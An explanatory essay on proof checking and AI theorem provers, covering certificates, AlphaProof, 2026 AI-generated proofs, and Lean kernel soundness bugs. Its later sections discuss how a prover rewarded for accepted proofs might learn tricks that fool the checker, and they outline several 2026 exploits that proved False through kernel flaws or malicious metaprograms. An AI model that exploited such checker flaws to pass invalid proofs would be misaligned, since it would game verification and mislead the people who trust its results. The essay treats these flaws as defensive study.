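Gödel also asked in his letter how quickly a machine could tell whether a number is prime. A number that is not prime has an obvious certificate, which is a pair of smaller numbers that multiply to give it. In 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate too, which is less obvious because certifying a prime seems to require showing that no such factors exist.

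For 31, the certificate is the number 3 together with the factorization 30 = 2 × 3 × 5. The checker confirms that 3³⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 31. It then divides the exponent 30 by each of its prime factors and confirms that 3¹⁵, 3¹⁰ and 3⁶ leave remainders other than 1 (30, 25 and 16). So the powers of 3 pass through thirty different remainders before they repeat. None of these can share a factor with 31, and since there are thirty of them, they must be all the numbers from 1 to 30. Therefore 31 has no factors other than itself and 1.

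For a larger prime, the certificate must also show that the factors in the list are prime, using smaller certificates of the same kind. Pratt proved that the total length of these certificates grows only polynomially with the number of digits in the prime. Generating them is harder than checking them because it requires factorizing the number just below the prime, and no publicly known method does that quickly for all large numbers.

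In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time method that decides whether a number is prime without needing a certificate. Deciding primality had therefore seemed harder than checking a certificate at least partly because no one had yet found such a method.

### When the answer is no

Restoring clause 8 rules out the last two assignments, because the clause fails when a is false and b and d are true. The formula now has no solution for the generator to output. The generator could instead list all sixteen assignments and name a clause that each one breaks, but the list would double in length with every extra variable.

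A refutation can be shorter than the search that found it. Each line adds a clause that follows from the earlier ones, until the clauses contradict each other. The checker tests a line by assuming its clause is false and following the consequences until an earlier clause becomes false.

| New line | Suppose | Forced values (clause responsible) | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | a and b false | c false (1), d true (5) | 3 |
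| a | a false | b true (first new line), d false (8), c true (5) | 4 |
| b | b false, with a true from the line above | d true (7), c false (6) | 3 |
| Contradiction | nothing new; a and b are true | c true (2), d false (6) | 4 |

Four lines replaced sixteen here, but nobody has shown that every formula without a solution has a short refutation. Cook and Robert Reckhow proved in 1979 that some proof system has short refutations for all such formulas if and only if every question in NP has short certificates for "no" as well as for "yes". Most researchers doubt that every NP question has both. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp therefore call short certificates unlikely in the worst case in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016).

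Some proof systems are known to have no short proofs of certain statements. Resolution has a single rule, which derives "A or B" from "x or A" and "not x or B". In 1985 Armin Haken applied it to the pigeonhole principle, which states that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. For ten holes, the denial of this principle can be written as a formula with 110 variables and 561 clauses. Haken proved that the shortest resolution refutations of these formulas grow exponentially with the number of holes, so a checker would reject anything shorter.

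People find the pigeonhole principle obvious because they can count, but counting in resolution is very clumsy. Short refutations exist if we also allow new variables that abbreviate combinations of old ones. Haken's result is therefore a limit on resolution, and a generator that uses a richer proof language may avoid it. DRAT, the certificate format that Heule and colleagues used, is as powerful as resolution with such abbreviations.

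### Short proofs that take a long time to check

Tegmark and Omohundro's example, Metamath, has a checker that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. The kernels of Lean and Rocq can take far longer than a proof's length suggests, because they accept a step of the form "both sides compute to the same value" and carry out the computation themselves. Suppose we define f(0) = 1 and f(S(n)) = f(n) + f(n), so that f doubles each time. To check a one-line proof about f(40), a kernel that follows these equations literally could have to write out more than a trillion S's. With a faster-growing function, the check could take longer than the age of the universe.

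Whoever runs the checker can set a time limit and reject any proof that takes longer to check. This is sound, though it means rejecting some valid proofs.

The time needed to check a SAT certificate depends on how much detail the generator includes. A DRAT certificate lists the new clauses but not the earlier ones that justify them, so the checker has to search for those. Checking typically takes about twice as long as solving the problem, according to *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (2021). *Fast Verifying Proofs of Propositional Unsatisfiability via Window Shifting* (2016) reports that the 2016 SAT Competition gave solvers 5,000 seconds per problem and checkers 20,000.

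The remedy is to supply hints like the clause numbers in the table above. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues tested this on 280 formulas from SAT competitions. A checker that used hints finished in 14 minutes, while a standard checker without them took 30 hours. A working version of the faster checker takes only 25 lines of Python. An untrusted program can write the hints, since a bad hint only leads to a rejection. But a program still has to find them, and in this experiment a modified version of the slow checker did so. Later solvers can write hints as they go. *Happy Ending* (2024), a computer proof in geometry, used one of these solvers with a formally verified checker.

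### What two very large proofs cost

A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Heule and colleagues used Boolean formulas to find out whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. They found that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. A valid colouring up to 7,824 takes about a second to check, but the impossibility proof takes much longer. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later checked that proof again, using a checker that they had proved sound in Rocq.

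| Stage | Processor-hours | Size of data |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the proof (Heule and colleagues) | about 35,000 | almost 200 TB |
| Checking it (Heule and colleagues) | about 16,000 | the same 200 TB |
| Regenerating it from a compact certificate (Heule and colleagues) | about 13,000 | 68 GB |
| Adding hints (Cruz-Filipe and colleagues) | about 20,900 | 389 TB |
| Checking it with the verified checker (Cruz-Filipe and colleagues) | about 62,600 | the same 389 TB |

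The original check took less than half as long as the search. But almost nobody can download the 200-terabyte proof, so a sceptic would have to regenerate it from the 68-gigabyte certificate and then check it. This would take about 29,000 hours, more than four-fifths of the time needed to find the proof. The verified checker alone used nearly twice as many processor-hours as the original search, although the two teams' hours may not be exactly comparable.

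The search figure also excludes the work of tuning the solver, which people checking the proof don't have to repeat. Heule and colleagues estimated that the search would take 300,000 hours with the solver's default settings, and they adjusted the settings by hand to bring that down to 35,000.

The effort behind a proof from October 2026 is harder to estimate. Multiplying two 3×3 grids of numbers ordinarily takes 27 multiplications, and in 1976 Julian Laderman found a method that uses 23. His method is easy to check by expanding the 23 products. Showing that 22 are never enough requires ruling out every method that uses 22. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) does this for arithmetic in which the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. AI tools helped find the argument and write the Lean proofs.

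Searching and checking together took 478,000 vCPU-hours (a vCPU is a unit of rented processing power), or about 55 years on a single vCPU. Tomar doesn't break down this total, so we can't tell whether checking took less computation than searching. The search programs produced about 13 terabytes of certificates. The checkers examined them as they arrived, and Tomar then discarded all but small samples. Most of the checks ran as compiled code, which is faster but enlarges the trusted base.

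Tomar also produced a second proof in which Lean's kernel evaluates every check. Building it took about 530,000 vCPU-hours, even though the kernel is 100 to 1,000 times slower than compiled code. Further theorems that narrow the search probably kept the computing time down. Tomar deleted most of the detail after checking it, so anyone repeating the whole check must first regenerate the proof.

Difficulty alone does not make a proof require this much computation to check. Earlier in 2026, *Automated Lower Bounds for Small Matrix Multiplication Complexity over Finite Fields* (Wang, 2026) proved that the same task needs at least 20 multiplications. This result was also new. The search took an hour and a half on a laptop, but the certificate is short and takes seconds to check.

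So the theory guarantees only that checking is fast relative to the length of a fully spelled-out proof, not that the proof will be short. When an AI system generates the proofs, the time spent rejecting bad ones also matters. If the system is right only once in a hundred attempts, the checker has to process about a hundred proofs for each one it accepts, which is easy when a check takes seconds but impractical when it takes 16,000 hours.

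## How neural models propose proofs and learn from the checker

A checker can also help a generator improve without a mathematician having to mark any proofs. The generator can use the error message from a rejected proof in its next attempt, and its developers can train it on the proofs that passed.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose the formal statement is "if P and Q, then Q and P". A neural network proposes a tactic, say "assume P and Q, and call this h". Lean runs the tactic and returns the remaining goal, "Q and P", with h available. The network proposes splitting this into two goals, Q and P. It tries to prove Q with the first half of h, but Lean returns an error because that half gives P. The network then uses the second half to prove Q and the first half to prove P. Lean's kernel checks the finished proof. Each goal can now be added to the training data with the tactic that worked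 on it, and training on these pairs makes the network more likely to propose similar tactics for similar goals.

This is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and rewards success. OpenAI built an early prover for Lean in a similar way. After eight rounds of searching for proofs and retraining on them, it solved 41.2 per cent of miniF2F, a collection of 488 competition-style problems, compared with the previous record of 29.3 per cent.

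OpenAI gives two reasons why proving is harder to learn than a board game. First, a Go player chooses from a finite list of moves, but a tactic can contain any mathematical expression. One problem asked for a proof that ((n+2)! − (n+1)!)/n! is always a perfect square, and the network had to come up with the square root, n + 1, by itself. Second, a Go program can play against itself, so it always has an opponent of its own strength, but a prover has no opponent. If a statement is far too hard, every attempt fails and the prover has no success to learn from, so the developers have to supply statements of many difficulties.

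### Steps, whole proofs and lemmas

Suppose a proof takes twenty tactics, and the network has an even chance of choosing the right one each time. If it writes the whole proof in one go, it succeeds about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). If it could find out after each tactic whether the choice was right, it would need to try only about forty tactics on average. However, Lean reports only whether a tactic is legal, and many legal tactics don't lead to a proof. Systems that work step by step therefore use tree search, which keeps many partial proofs going at once and estimates how close each one is to completion.

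Other systems write a whole proof and then repair it. *Prover Agent* (Baba, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which o3-mini, an OpenAI language model, wrote a correct and complete Lean proof of a competition-level problem only 6 per cent of the time when given one attempt. In the paper's own system, one model writes an argument in ordinary language and a second turns it into Lean. If several attempts fail, the system takes the draft with the fewest errors, gives the second model the error messages and their locations, and has it write a corrected version, which can keep the parts that were already correct.

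If repair fails too, the system proposes lemmas, which are smaller statements that might help prove the main one. To prove that n² + an is even whenever a is odd, it might start with the cases a = 1 and a = 3, which may suggest a method even if neither appears in the final proof. It keeps only the lemmas that Lean accepts. In the twenty-tactic example, splitting the proof into four lemmas of five tactics each would cut the expected number of attempts from a million to 128, because each lemma takes 32 attempts on average. This assumes that somebody has already found the right four lemmas, which may be the hardest part.

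Baba and colleagues reached 86.1 per cent on miniF2F with small models. That was a strong score for 2025, but the benchmark is now too easy to separate the best systems.

### AlphaProof in detail

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's tree-search system. Its design follows AlphaZero, the company's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Given a goal in Lean, AlphaProof's network outputs a list of promising tactics and an estimate of how many more tactics the proof will need.

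Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score better. When a goal splits into parts, only the part that needs the most tactics counts. A split into parts that need 3 and 10 more tactics scores −10, while a split into parts that need 6 and 7 scores −7, although both total 13. This encourages the network to split a problem into pieces of similar difficulty.

To decide which tactic to explore next, the search gives each one a score. In simplified form, the score is

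γⁿ⁻¹ + c × p × √N / (k + 1).

Here n is the estimated number of tactics left, p is the probability the network assigns to this tactic, k is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all tactics at this point. The developers choose c and γ, with γ below 1. The first term favours tactics that seem close to finishing the proof, and the second favours those the search has tried less often.

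In an example with γ = 0.9 and c = 1, tactic A seems to be 5 steps from the end of the proof, has p = 0.6, and has been tried 96 times. Tactic B seems to be 12 steps from the end, has p = 0.4, and has been tried 4 times. A scores 0.66 + 0.06 = 0.72 and B scores 0.31 + 0.80 = 1.11, so the search tries B. If B looks no better after six more tries, its score drops to 0.69 and the search goes back to A.

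Before any of this, the developers trained the network on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 pairs of goals and tactics from Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs written by people. The network then needed problems to practise on, but people had put only a few thousand suitable ones into Lean. The developers therefore trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It produced many versions of each, about 80 million formal statements in total.

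Many of these were mistranslations. In a test on 50 olympiad problems, the translator got 60 per cent right. These errors did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. The system chose between proving and disproving at random. It favoured problems that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and allowed more search on those that AlphaProof had failed to solve. The network learned only from successful proofs and disproofs.

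Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip). The main round of training on them took less, about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it receives the question. It generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases and generalizations, and trains a specialist copy of the network on them. The last two rows of the table show results from this method, and the first two show results from tree search alone.

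| Computing per problem | miniF2F | Past olympiad problems (no geometry) | Putnam (undergraduate competition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier system in the comparison, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, had solved 88.9 per cent of miniF2F and 5.3 per cent of the Putnam problems. (AlphaProof used a corrected version of miniF2F, so the Putnam gap is the more telling one.)

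For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts wrote the formal problem statements by hand. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini guessed hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then proved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each proof took two or three days, far longer than the contestants had. Together with another DeepMind system that handled geometry, it scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Google DeepMind ran the benchmark tests itself, but the paper includes the three olympiad proofs, and anyone with Lean can check them.

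To switch from proving P to disproving it, AlphaProof's training software uses a private axiom that turns a proof of "not P" into a proof of P. If left in a finished proof, such an axiom could be used to prove anything. So in addition to the checks in the loop, the software runs every proof through the ordinary version of Lean at the end and checks that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

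### What 50,000 attempts can do

A generator that is nearly always wrong can still be useful, because the checker can identify the attempts that succeed. If each attempt at a statement has a 0.0001 probability of success, the chance that 50,000 independent attempts all fail is 0.9999 to the power of 50,000, or about 0.7 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 99.3 per cent.

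Attempts by the same network are rarely independent. A success rate of 0.0001 might be an average over many statements, with the network succeeding once in a hundred tries on 1 per cent of them and never on the rest. Then 50,000 attempts at each statement would solve only 1 per cent of them. AlphaProof's results look closer to this than to the independent case. It solved 33.2 per cent of the olympiad problems in two minutes each. If every problem had the same chance of being solved in any two minutes, AlphaProof would have solved practically all of them in 12 hours, which is 360 times as long. It solved 43.7 per cent. The remaining problems needed something the network lacked, which is presumably why training on variants helped.

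Now suppose the checker has a flaw and wrongly accepts one attempt in a million. In 50,000 attempts we would expect five valid proofs and 0.05 invalid ones that pass. About 1 per cent of accepted proofs would be wrong, which many people could tolerate. But this share rises for statements that are harder to prove. If valid proofs turn up only once in a million attempts, half of the accepted proofs are wrong. If the statement is false, every accepted proof is wrong, and 50,000 attempts have about a 5 per cent chance of producing one.

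A project with many statements will contain both kinds. Suppose that half of 1,000 statements are false and the other half have the original success rate of 0.0001. With 50,000 attempts at each statement, the checker would report about 521 as proved, including about 24 false ones.

Training can make this worse because an invalid proof that passes earns the same reward as a valid one. A valid proof helps only with its own statement and perhaps a few similar ones, whereas a trick that exploits the checker may work on any statement. If training raised the rate of valid proofs from one in ten thousand attempts to one in a thousand, and the rate of the trick from one in a million to one in a thousand, half of the accepted proofs would be invalid. The one-in-a-million rate is only an illustration, but kernels have had soundness bugs, including one that Lean's developers reported in August 2026.

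### The OpenAI manuscripts

The most prominent results of 2026 came from large language models that do much of their work in ordinary language. In August OpenAI released ten results on open problems, found by an internal version of its model Astra. thezvi quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions would cost about $2,000 at its prices for an existing model (*OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). People used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then formalized them in Lean, so the checker verified the finished arguments but did not guide the search for them.

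A month later OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalize and verify it. A few weeks later, seven specialists in formal proof wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that there seemed to be little doubt that the solution was correct, although the version in ordinary language was mostly incomprehensible. They attributed much of that confidence to the Lean proof.

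On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation of an unreleased model on roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model made progress on about 9 per cent of the problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

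Fewer than half of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports a share of about 42 per cent of the main results, according to OpenAI's repository. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a figure of around 45 per cent of the papers. In some cases the code does not cover the paper's main theorem.

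The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in its own audit.

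Buzzard notes that none of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that the checker works, because the same error caused all three withdrawals. About 55 per cent of the papers had no Lean code, so a single error occurring at random would more likely than not have been among them. The better reason to trust the formalized papers more is that Lean checks every sign.

Outside checks have covered only part of the release. Buzzard looked at thirty of the number-theory manuscripts soon after they appeared and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean verification. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some errors, possibly serious, in the papers without Lean code. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the verified papers first. Without a checker, readers have to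 find and reject the bad proofs themselves.

OpenAI also says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Lean can't confirm that, because a proof doesn't show how many failures came before it or how much help the generator had. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can run the model. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which OpenAI says number in the thousands.

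### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but nobody had put the whole argument into a form that a computer could check. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents did so in eleven days, according to Anthropic. An agent here is a copy of the model that works on its own part of a task and can use software such as Lean.

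The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The attempt succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that organizes a proof as a network of linked statements. An agent could look up which statements still needed proofs, choose one, and use other statements without loading their proofs. This is the lemma method on a very large scale. Anthropic counts about 29,500 intermediate theorems, 13 million lines of Lean and six billion tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), or roughly 200,000 tokens per theorem, including failed attempts.

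Working this way, one false lemma can waste all the work that depends on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* recounts that agents therefore usually checked each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several false ones early. These checks saved time, but they were only a language model's opinion, and the correctness of the final proof does not rest on them.

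The agents also misjudged their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, they allowed one to three weeks in their shared plan for the rest of a theorem by Barry Mazur that the proof relies on, but they finished it that evening.

People set priorities and offered encouragement, but the only mathematics or Lean code they wrote during the run was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents built on existing human work, following a published version of Wiles's argument, using Mathlib throughout, and adapting 106 files from two earlier projects.

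The account of how the run went comes entirely from Anthropic, but the result has had some outside scrutiny. Anthropic asked Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, to examine the code. His own computer ran out of memory, and he told the company he could make no claims until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there. He concluded that it proves the theorem with no assumptions beyond the axioms of mathematics.

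He is nevertheless continuing his own version, which follows a more modern proof. Avigad and colleagues think Anthropic's code probably has little lasting value, because people formalize a theorem they already believe so that they can understand and reuse the pieces. They describe a similar case from February 2026, when the company Math, Inc. formally proved results on packing spheres in higher dimensions. Mathematicians who were already formalizing the eight-dimensional case tried to clean up the AI-generated code, but found that throwing it away and starting again was easier, still with AI's help.

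Axiom, another AI company, has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. Buzzard reports that even the file stating the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library, and that he had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions that matter.

### Proofs about programs

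The same loop works for software, but the generator often has to write the program as well as the proof, a task researchers call vericoding. The success rates that Tegmark quoted, lowest in Lean and highest in Dafny, are for this task. They reflect the languages as much as the models. Dafny passes most of the detailed reasoning to an automatic solver, so the model mainly has to supply the program and some hints, whereas in Lean it has to write more of the proof itself. However, Dafny has a larger trusted base, which includes the solver.

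Errors are harder to interpret in program verification than in mathematics. When Lean rejects a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem is still true and the proof needs work. If a proof about a new program is rejected, the program itself may be wrong, in which case repairing the proof will not help. However, the generator can often produce a simpler program that is easier to verify.

Models have needed less help with such proofs over time. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, published by the formal methods company Galois when Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was new, reports that the agent could complete many complex proof steps independently, which surprised the author, but still needed an expert as its "project manager". In the later compiler proof in Rocq, Claude needed only occasional advice. Both accounts come from experts who knew when the model was stuck, so they don't show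 how often it would succeed for someone who couldn't tell.

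## Whether a generator can fool the checker

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument depends on the checker being sound. Mathematicians who write their own proofs rarely run into soundness bugs, because they aren't looking for them and gain nothing from a false proof. In 2026, AI systems helped find a series of these bugs. One false proof passed both Lean's kernel and a recent version of the main independent checker.

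### Proofs as terms

Lean represents a proof as an expression called a term, and every term has a type. The number 3, for example, is a term whose type is "whole number". A statement is a type too, and its proofs are the terms of that type. To check a proof, the kernel computes the term's type and compares it with the statement.

Take "if P and Q, then Q and P" again. Its proof is a function that takes a proof h of "P and Q" and returns a pair, the second half of h followed by the first half. The kernel works from the inside out:

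1. By assumption, h has the type "P and Q".
2. The second half of h therefore has the type Q, and the first half has the type P.
3. A pair made from a proof of Q and a proof of P has the type "Q and P".
4. A function that turns h into this pair has the type "if P and Q, then Q and P", which matches the statement.

If the generator had left the halves in their original order, the kernel would have derived "if P and Q, then P and Q" and rejected the proof.

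The kernel often has to compute to make the comparison. For example, it accepts a proof of 4 = 4 as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4, because it evaluates 2 + 2 and finds that the two statements are the same. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, lists its core operations as working out types, evaluating expressions and deciding whether two expressions are equal by definition. It also describes optional extensions that let the kernel handle whole numbers and text directly.

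The kernel also has to check new definitions. When a user declares a new type, the kernel generates a rule for reasoning about it, called a recursor. For the whole numbers, the recursor is the principle of induction: if a statement holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every whole number.

A bad declaration can make the whole system inconsistent. Suppose a user declares a statement D and stipulates that any refutation of D counts as a proof of D. Then D cannot be true, since every proof of it would contain its own refutation. But this argument is a refutation of D, and therefore a proof of D. The kernel rejects such declarations, but the rules that separate them from harmless ones are intricate, and several of the bugs of 2026 were in this part of the kernel.

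A single bug in the checker can make every statement provable. Lean has a statement called False, which should have no proof. Every statement follows from False, so anyone who can prove it needs only one more line to prove either Fermat's Last Theorem or its negation.

The rest of Lean is far larger than the kernel and has its own type checker. In an exchange with Wieser, Mario Carneiro, a developer of proof assistants, called the kernel "a kind of backup plan" for when that type checker goes wrong (Carneiro and Wieser 2024).

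### The rest of the trusted base

A proof that the kernel accepts is only as reliable as several other things:

- Axioms: Lean has three standard ones. Under the first, two statements that imply each other are equal. The second lets a proof choose a member of any collection that is not empty, and the third lets Lean treat equivalent objects, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, as equal. A generator can add axioms of its own, so somebody has to look at the list that Lean prints for the finished theorem.
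- Compiler and libraries: The official kernel is a C++ program. It needs a compiler to turn it into machine code, Lean's runtime system to manage its memory, and a library called GMP for arithmetic with large numbers.
- Hardware: A memory fault could turn a rejection into an acceptance, although repeating the check on another machine would probably expose it.

The formal statement belongs on the list too, but no improvement to the checker can put a wrong statement right.

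A Lean command called native_decide adds to the list of axioms a proof depends on. If a proof depends on a program returning "yes" in ten million cases, the kernel can evaluate the program by its own rules, but this is slow. With native_decide, Lean compiles the program, runs it, and accepts the answer as a new axiom. Tomar's first proof about matrix multiplication has one extra axiom for each such evaluation, so it depends on Lean's compiler and runtime as well as the kernel. The second proof uses only the three standard axioms.

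### Turning source code into data

A Lean file can contain metaprograms as well as proofs. Metaprograms are programs that run while Lean reads the file. Tactics are metaprograms, so banning metaprograms would make Lean almost unusable. But a malicious metaprogram runs in the same process as the kernel and may be able to tamper with the kernel's memory or add a theorem that the kernel never checked. In a discussion involving Adjedj and Ullrich (2023), Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's main developers, called this arrangement "inherently problematic for absolute soundness" and recommended external checkers as the best defence.

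The usual remedy is to run the untrusted source in isolation, write out the finished terms as plain data, and hand the data to a fresh checker in another process. The data file lists definitions, statements and proof terms, and contains no executable code. The de Bruijn criterion is useful here because the recipient can choose which program checks the data.

Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs that may be dishonest, automates these steps. The user supplies a list of permitted axioms and a trusted file containing the statement. Comparator builds the generator's solution in a sandbox and exports it. It then confirms that the exported theorem matches the trusted statement and uses only the permitted axioms. It also has Lean's kernel check the proof again. Users can also check the same data with nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

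This defeats rogue metaprograms and hidden axioms. It is no defence against a kernel bug that plain data can trigger.

### The bugs of 2026

*Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* reports that people found about one critical bug a year in Rocq, which was then called Coq. In March 2026 a researcher using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq, as well as bugs in some Lean checkers. If each of the seven relied on a different bug, that is about as many as people would have found in seven years at the earlier rate. The same model wrote the compiler proof described earlier, so anyone who relies on that proof has good reason to recheck it with a repaired version of Rocq.

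Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug in Lean's kernel that Lean's developers fixed on 22 July. Exploiting it required a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel. *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, notes that such a metaprogram could already cheat in cruder ways and that the bug did not affect Comparator.

The next bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel accepted it even though it was invalid. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture.

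On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug, which became issue #14576. Lean's developers prepared a fix within an hour. The kernel had been dropping one part of certain complicated type declarations without checking it. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the mistake, but a metaprogram can send a declaration straight to the kernel. Unlike the bug fixed six days earlier, this one could still be exploited after export, so a user who ran Comparator with only the official kernel was exposed.

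The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) states that nanoda did not have the bug. Yet Kumar's disproof passed a week-old version of nanoda, according to a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Both accounts are right, because nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel dropped, but older versions had an unrelated bug, a missing check on a name. In the disproof, that part contained something the older versions wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and the fix came out a week before anyone reported Lean's, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof.

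Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, although he could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both bugs were found then because models had become strong enough to find them. The events of August fit his suggestion.

By 10 August, Lean's developers had fixed five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), two of the five affected Comparator users unless they also ran an external checker such as nanoda. Then Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal models, reported three more ways to prove False.

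One bug involved equality. To save time, the kernel recorded expressions it had found equal. If it had found that a equals b and b equals c, it treated a and c as equal without testing them. This inference is mathematically valid, but the kernel's test sometimes fails to recognize that two expressions are equal. The kernel could therefore treat the same two expressions as unequal early in a check and equal later. A carefully constructed input used this inconsistency to produce a recursor that did not match its own computation rule.

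Another bug came from the difference between proofs and data. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal, so it must not let anyone extract data from them. Otherwise one proof that an even number exists might yield 0 and another 2, and since the proofs count as equal, 0 would equal 2. The kernel therefore has to recognize when it is dealing with a proof. In some cases where it failed to do so, it allowed the extraction instead of rejecting the term. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof.

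The third was a memory error. Lean counts the references to each object in memory, using a counter that overflows at about 2.1 billion. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use the overflow to corrupt the kernel's memory and obtain a proof of False. Nanoda does not use Lean's runtime and was unaffected.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the notes for the 21 August release, lists fixes for all three, along with some precautions. The kernel now checks the recursors it generates, which it previously accepted without checking. It rejects whole numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes, or roughly 300 million digits, so a short proof can no longer make it compute an astronomically large number. Lean also requires a newer version of GMP, because bugs in the old one could produce wrong results in rare cases.

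September's bug was outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a tiny "proof" of the theorem with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The security company's researchers found the flaw while testing GPT-5.6 for code review, and traced it to a low-level function that cuts up strings of text. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) records two fixes to this function, one for a mismatch between what the compiled code did and how Lean's logic defined it. Users risk this kind of mismatch when they accept compiled code's answers as axioms.

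The developers also note that Selsam's three bugs require deliberately constructed input, so they matter only to people who check proofs from untrusted sources. An AI prover is an untrusted source, so the bugs matter here. However, they came from adversarial testing, in which people directed models to attack the kernel, so they show what a model can find when told to look. A prover rewarded only for accepted proofs might find the same bugs by accident during training, but none of these cases shows that happening.

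### Several kernels instead of one

A second kernel helps only if it has different bugs. The results below show how two alternative kernels performed on four of the official kernel's bugs.

| Bug in the official kernel | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a type declaration (July) | Did not have it, but an older version had another bug that the same proof exploited | Had the same bug |
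| Inconsistent answers about equality (August) | Rejected both known exploits | – |
| Data extracted from proofs (August) | Accepted the false proof | Probably did not have it |
| Memory corruption (August) | Unaffected | Runs on the same runtime |

Lean4Lean, a checker Carneiro wrote in Lean, had the July bug because its code for new types is a port of the official kernel's. Nanoda was implemented separately in another programming language but still had the same mistake about proofs and data. Programmers who implement the same complicated rules can easily make the same mistakes in the difficult parts, particularly if they use an existing kernel as a guide.

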